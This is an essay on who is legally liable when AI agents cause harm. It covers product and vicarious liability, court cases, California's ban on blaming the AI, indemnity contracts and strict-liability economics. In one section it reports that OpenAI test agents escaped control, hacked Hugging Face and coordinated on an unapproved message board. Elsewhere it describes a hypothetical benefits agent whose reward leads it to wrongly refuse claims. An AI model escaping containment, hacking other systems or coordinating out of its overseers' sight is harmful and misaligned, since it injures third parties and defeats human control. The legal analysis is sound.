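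Under strict product liability, a manufacturer pays for the harm that a defective product causes, even if the manufacturer was careful. The rule works well for a bottle that explodes because it left the factory cracked, since a court can compare it with sound bottles. The benefits agent was working as its training had left it when it refused the roofer, so his lawyers would have to argue that its design was defective.

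To decide whether a product's design is defective, many American courts ask whether the maker could have used a reasonable alternative design. An agent trained with a reward that led it to refuse people who seldom appeal would probably count as defective, because the supplier could have trained it on experts' decisions instead. If nobody could build a better agent, one that wrongly refused 3% of valid claims would probably not be considered defective. In practice, this test is close to asking whether the supplier was negligent.

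It is also uncertain whether American courts will treat software as a product. The law firm Dickinson Wright's survey *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) mentions *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot company go ahead in 2025. A bill called the AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Josh Hawley's office.

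The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider how any ability to keep learning after sale affects the product.

The directive also makes a defect easier to prove. If the victim presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer does not comply. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim may only have to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The manufacturer can rebut either presumption. It can also escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless national law excludes this defence.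 Countries that allow this defence will leave some victims uncompensated in the cases where Matthias's argument is strongest.

The directive does little for the roofer, however, because it covers death, injury, property damage and loss of data, but not purely financial loss. He might have a claim if the refusal caused a medically recognised psychological illness. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims. It would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's breach of duty had led to an AI system's output. That might have helped with financial losses too, where national law compensates them. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

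### Employees, tools and suppliers

Under vicarious liability, an employer is usually liable for the wrongs its employees commit at work, even if it chose and supervised them well. If a human official had carelessly overlooked the surgeon's letter, and the law allowed a claim for that, the agency could be liable without any fault of its own. But software is not a legal person, so it cannot commit a legal wrong for which the agency could be vicariously liable.

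According to Dickinson Wright, the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. The agency therefore cannot disown the refusal, but the roofer may have to prove that the agency itself was careless. His claim could be weaker simply because the agency had replaced an official with software.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held an airline responsible for wrong information given by its chatbot. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It wrongly answered that passengers could apply for the reduction after buying a ticket. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot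 accurate, and ordered it to pay about 800 Canadian dollars including costs.

The roofer could cite *Moffatt* if the agency blamed its agent. But the airline in that case could have caught the error by comparing the chatbot's answer with a page on its own website, whereas checking a disability decision takes judgement. The ruling also came from a small-claims tribunal, whose decisions do not bind courts.

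*Mobley v. Workday* concerns whether a software supplier can be liable for discrimination in hiring. Derek Mobley says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment software and was rejected every time, and that the software discriminated by race, age and disability. In 2024 a federal court in California let him proceed on the theory that Workday the company, not its software, had acted as the employers' legal agent, because they had allegedly let it make part of their hiring decisions. The court did not decide whether any discrimination had occurred.

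The court dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but allowed a claim that the software had an unjustified effect on protected groups. The second kind of claim suits learned systems well because the claimant does not have to show that anyone intended the result. The roofer would find such a claim difficult, because discrimination law protects people by age and disability but seldom by occupation. He would have to show that by disadvantaging manual workers, the agent also disadvantages older people or people with certain disabilities.

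### Criminal intent

Most serious crimes require intention, knowledge or at least recklessness, which means consciously taking an unjustified risk. American hacking law generally applies only to someone who gains access to a computer intentionally or knowingly. As Dickinson Wright points out, intent or knowledge is hard to prove against a company that did not know its agent was breaking into anything. A company that told its agent to break in could not claim ignorance.

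The engineer at the benefits office who worked out which claimants the reward would fail, and used it anyway, has the most guilty state of mind. Even she probably committed no crime unless she lied about it, because few legislatures have made it a crime to design a bad decision procedure.

On 1 October 2026, US senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would relax the intent requirement for hacking. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would apply to anyone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they failed to put reasonable safeguards on an agent that they knew, or had reason to know, could hack. On 9 November, Dickinson Wright still described the bill as one that might pass.

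An agent probably can't be reckless in the legal sense, because recklessness requires consciously taking a risk and it is doubtful that agents do. Hawley put it more clearly in an article quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, where he wrote that users should be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". Under that standard, a prosecutor would examine what the user knew and did.

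"Had reason to know" is a much weaker standard than intent, and critics may fairly object to imprisoning people for what they failed to realise. The bill would be easier to defend if it reserved prison for conscious risk-taking and used the weaker standard only for compensation.

### California's ban on blaming the machine

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, passed as AB 316, took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars anyone sued over harm allegedly caused by artificial intelligence they "developed, modified, or used" from arguing that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". Defendants may still raise any other defence, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and evidence that someone else was partly at fault.

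The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", which seems accurate. The prohibition does not make anyone liable, and a claimant who relies on negligence must still prove that the defendant failed to take ordinary care, as California already required. The supplier could not tell a Californian court that the agent had refused the roofer on its own initiative, but it could argue that no careful company would have foreseen that kind of error. In California, the supplier could therefore still use Matthias's argument as a claim about foreseeability, which it would have to support with evidence about its tests.

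### Who pays under the contract?

While some legislators try to make developers liable, developers are writing contracts that pass the cost to their customers. National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms* describes terms that Meta set to take effect on 30 October 2026. They make business customers "solely responsible" for the risks and output of Meta's AI features. Customers who use Meta's business agents must also indemnify the company, which means repaying its losses and legal fees if someone sues over what an agent did.

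The roofer never signed such a contract, so it cannot remove his claim against the supplier, but it can change who finally pays. If a court awards him 2,000 euros and again puts 60% of the fault on the supplier, an indemnity would make the agency pay the full amount instead of 800 euros, plus the supplier's lawyers' fees. The supplier, which chose the reward, would then have little financial reason to choose a better one unless customers started to leave. The European directive forbids contract terms that limit a manufacturer's liability to the victim, but it leaves businesses largely free to agree among themselves who pays.

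Suppliers can defend such terms by arguing that the maker of a general-purpose model may not know a customer is using it to decide disability claims, and that the customer can choose safer uses or add checks. This argument is weak where the supplier trained the agent for that task, and where the customer has no access to the training data or tests. A national benefits agency may be able to negotiate the terms, but a small charity using the same software probably can't.

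Contracts can also require care. From 12 November 2026, the usage policy of the AI company Anthropic requires human oversight of high-impact decisions about people's rights and wellbeing, according to Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026). If the benefits agent ran on Anthropic's model, the head might well breach the policy by sending refusals that nobody had read. The roofer could cite that breach as evidence of carelessness, and Anthropic could cite it to argue that the agency alone was at fault.

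### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July, and OpenAI publicly acknowledged on 21 July that its agents had carried it out. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

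In Bovens's terms, OpenAI has since supplied a good deal of information. It published its own report, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated separately. METR found that about 700 agents had carried out the attack and that more than 1,200 had exchanged messages on an unapproved board (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI replied that it had engaged constructively with his office and that the state was singling it out over a problem every major AI company has found (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

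Hugging Face, the most obvious claimant, indicated that it would take no legal action, and the chip company Nvidia agreed to buy it. A non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI on 29 September instead. California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reports that LASST does not believe agents have hacked it, but wants a court order to stop OpenAI's technology from entering other people's computers without permission. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit".

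LASST relies on section 1714.46 to prevent OpenAI from blaming the agents, as Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains. This may not be enough. The section concerns harm "to the plaintiff", and the agents hacked another company, not LASST. California's hacking law also requires that OpenAI acted "knowingly", which LASST would still have to prove even if OpenAI could not blame the agents. LASST would have to show that knowingly running agents that might break out amounts to knowingly causing their access to the hacked company's systems.

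California's own case, filed on 16 November, avoids much of this difficulty. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning it harms or endangers a considerable number of people. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and notes that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Such public warnings make it easier to prove that a company foresaw the danger. Some companies may respond by saying less in public, although a court can also consider what a careful developer should have known.

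California wants OpenAI to change its practices, give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and pay $2,500 per defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI told the attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the penalty would be 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000, which would hardly affect so large a company. A court could count far more violations, for example one for every misled customer, so the total is hard to predict. An order to change OpenAI's testing would probably matter more than the penalty.

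Florida's attorney general has also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. When California filed its case, no court had ruled on whether OpenAI broke California law. OpenAI has paused the training of its latest models and held one model back from release. These are real setbacks for the company, but it chose them and can decide when they end.

People outside the United States may find it harder to get an explanation. The Californian complaint also says that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. At least one of the Australian sites that OpenAI's agents targeted held health information, according to Dickinson Wright. OpenAI says it has notified dozens of affected organisations, but notifying an organisation does not inform the people whose records it keeps. California's attorney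 general represents Californians, so Australians who use those sites would have to rely on their own government to question OpenAI.

### Dogs, foxes and wolves

Jordi Weinstock and his colleagues at Harvard want the law to sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether someone can answer for them. Their scheme, as Harvard Magazine describes it, compares AI systems to animals. They compared New York's chatbot to a Pomeranian. A risky system with an accountable owner is a pit bull, which calls for closer regulation. A harmless system without an owner, such as a freely copied language model that gives poor coding advice, is a fox, which society mostly tolerates. A dangerous system that nobody controls or answers for is a wolf.

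The Harvard group would keep AI "wolves" away from anything dangerous and give agents digital "dog tags" that record their owner, permissions and abilities. When nobody can trace an agent's harm to a person, Weinstock suggests industry-funded insurance pools, government compensation funds, or treating the agent somewhat like a corporation.

The benefits agent probably fits the pit bull category, because a wrongful refusal can make someone lose their home. The Hugging Face attack is harder to classify. The magazine presents it as a version of the wolf scenario, but OpenAI was known to own the agents, even though it had lost control of them. A developer should not be able to escape an owner's responsibility by losing control of its agents.

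Under traditional English law, the keeper of a wild animal was liable for any harm it did, but the keeper of a tame one who had not been negligent was liable only if he knew that particular animal was dangerous. If courts applied the second rule to the benefits office, the head would be strictly liable from the day a charity warned her about wrongful refusals. Claimants the agent had refused earlier would still have to prove negligence. The rule would also give the head a reason to avoid finding out about errors.

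### Should developers pay without fault?

At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, Hawley argued that AI developers should face the same product liability as other manufacturers (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). His bill with Murphy would exempt developers that have reasonable safeguards. Under strict liability for developers, the supplier would have to compensate the roofer even if its safeguards were excellent.

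The main argument for strict liability is that the roofer knows too little about the agent to prove carelessness. The economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1980 that strict liability also gives a company a reason to withhold a product where the harm exceeds the benefit, because the company must pay even for harm that reasonable care doesn't prevent. A company that is liable only for negligence can take reasonable care and ignore the remaining harm, however widely it sells the product.

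Refused claimants already bear the losses from wrongful refusals. If the supplier had to pay 2,000 euros for each of the year's 300 wrongful refusals, it would owe 600,000 euros and would probably raise its price. Opponents object to this cost. Spread over the year's 10,000 valid claims, it comes to 60 euros a claim.

The objection about innovation is more serious. Suppose again that officials used to refuse 500 valid claims a year and the agent refuses 300. If the law makes suppliers pay for every software error, but nobody has to pay for an official's error unless the official was negligent, an agency may keep the officials and wrongly refuse 200 more people a year than the agent would. Legislators can avoid this by making the agency pay for every wrongful refusal, whether a person or a machine made it. The agency would then prefer whichever method made fewer errors at a reasonable cost,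 and its contract could require the supplier to share the payments. For a benefits office, this seems better than strict liability for developers alone, because the head of the office also controls how many refusals a caseworker reads.

Strict liability gives weak incentives to a company that could not pay for the harm it might cause. For example, a developer with assets of 50 million euros might have an agent with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing 10 billion euros of damage. The expected damage is 10 million euros a year, so a safeguard that removes the risk for 1 million euros a year is worth buying from society's point of view. But the developer can lose only its assets, so its own expected loss is 50 million ÷ 1,000 = 50,000 euros a year, and it saves money by not buying the safeguard.

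Compulsory insurance can restore the incentive. If the law required cover of 2 billion euros, an insurer would have to charge at least 2 million euros a year for the unprotected agent, and the developer would save money by buying the safeguard. This works only if insurers can estimate the risk and check the safeguards, but they have little experience of rare disasters caused by AI. Many customers may also rely on one model, so a single fault could lead to thousands of claims at once. In 2024, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed combining strict liability and compulsory insurance with extra damages for smaller accidents that reveal a risk of a disaster too large to insure. Developers would then pay for some of that risk before the disaster, while someone could still collect the damages.

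Strict liability could also leave the roofer with less of an explanation. In a negligence case, his lawyers can demand the test results because they need to show what the supplier did wrong. If the supplier owed him 2,000 euros automatically, it could pay at once, and perhaps nobody would discover that the agent had ignored his occupation. Legislators who want both payment and an explanation would have to require companies to investigate and report serious errors even after paying compensation.
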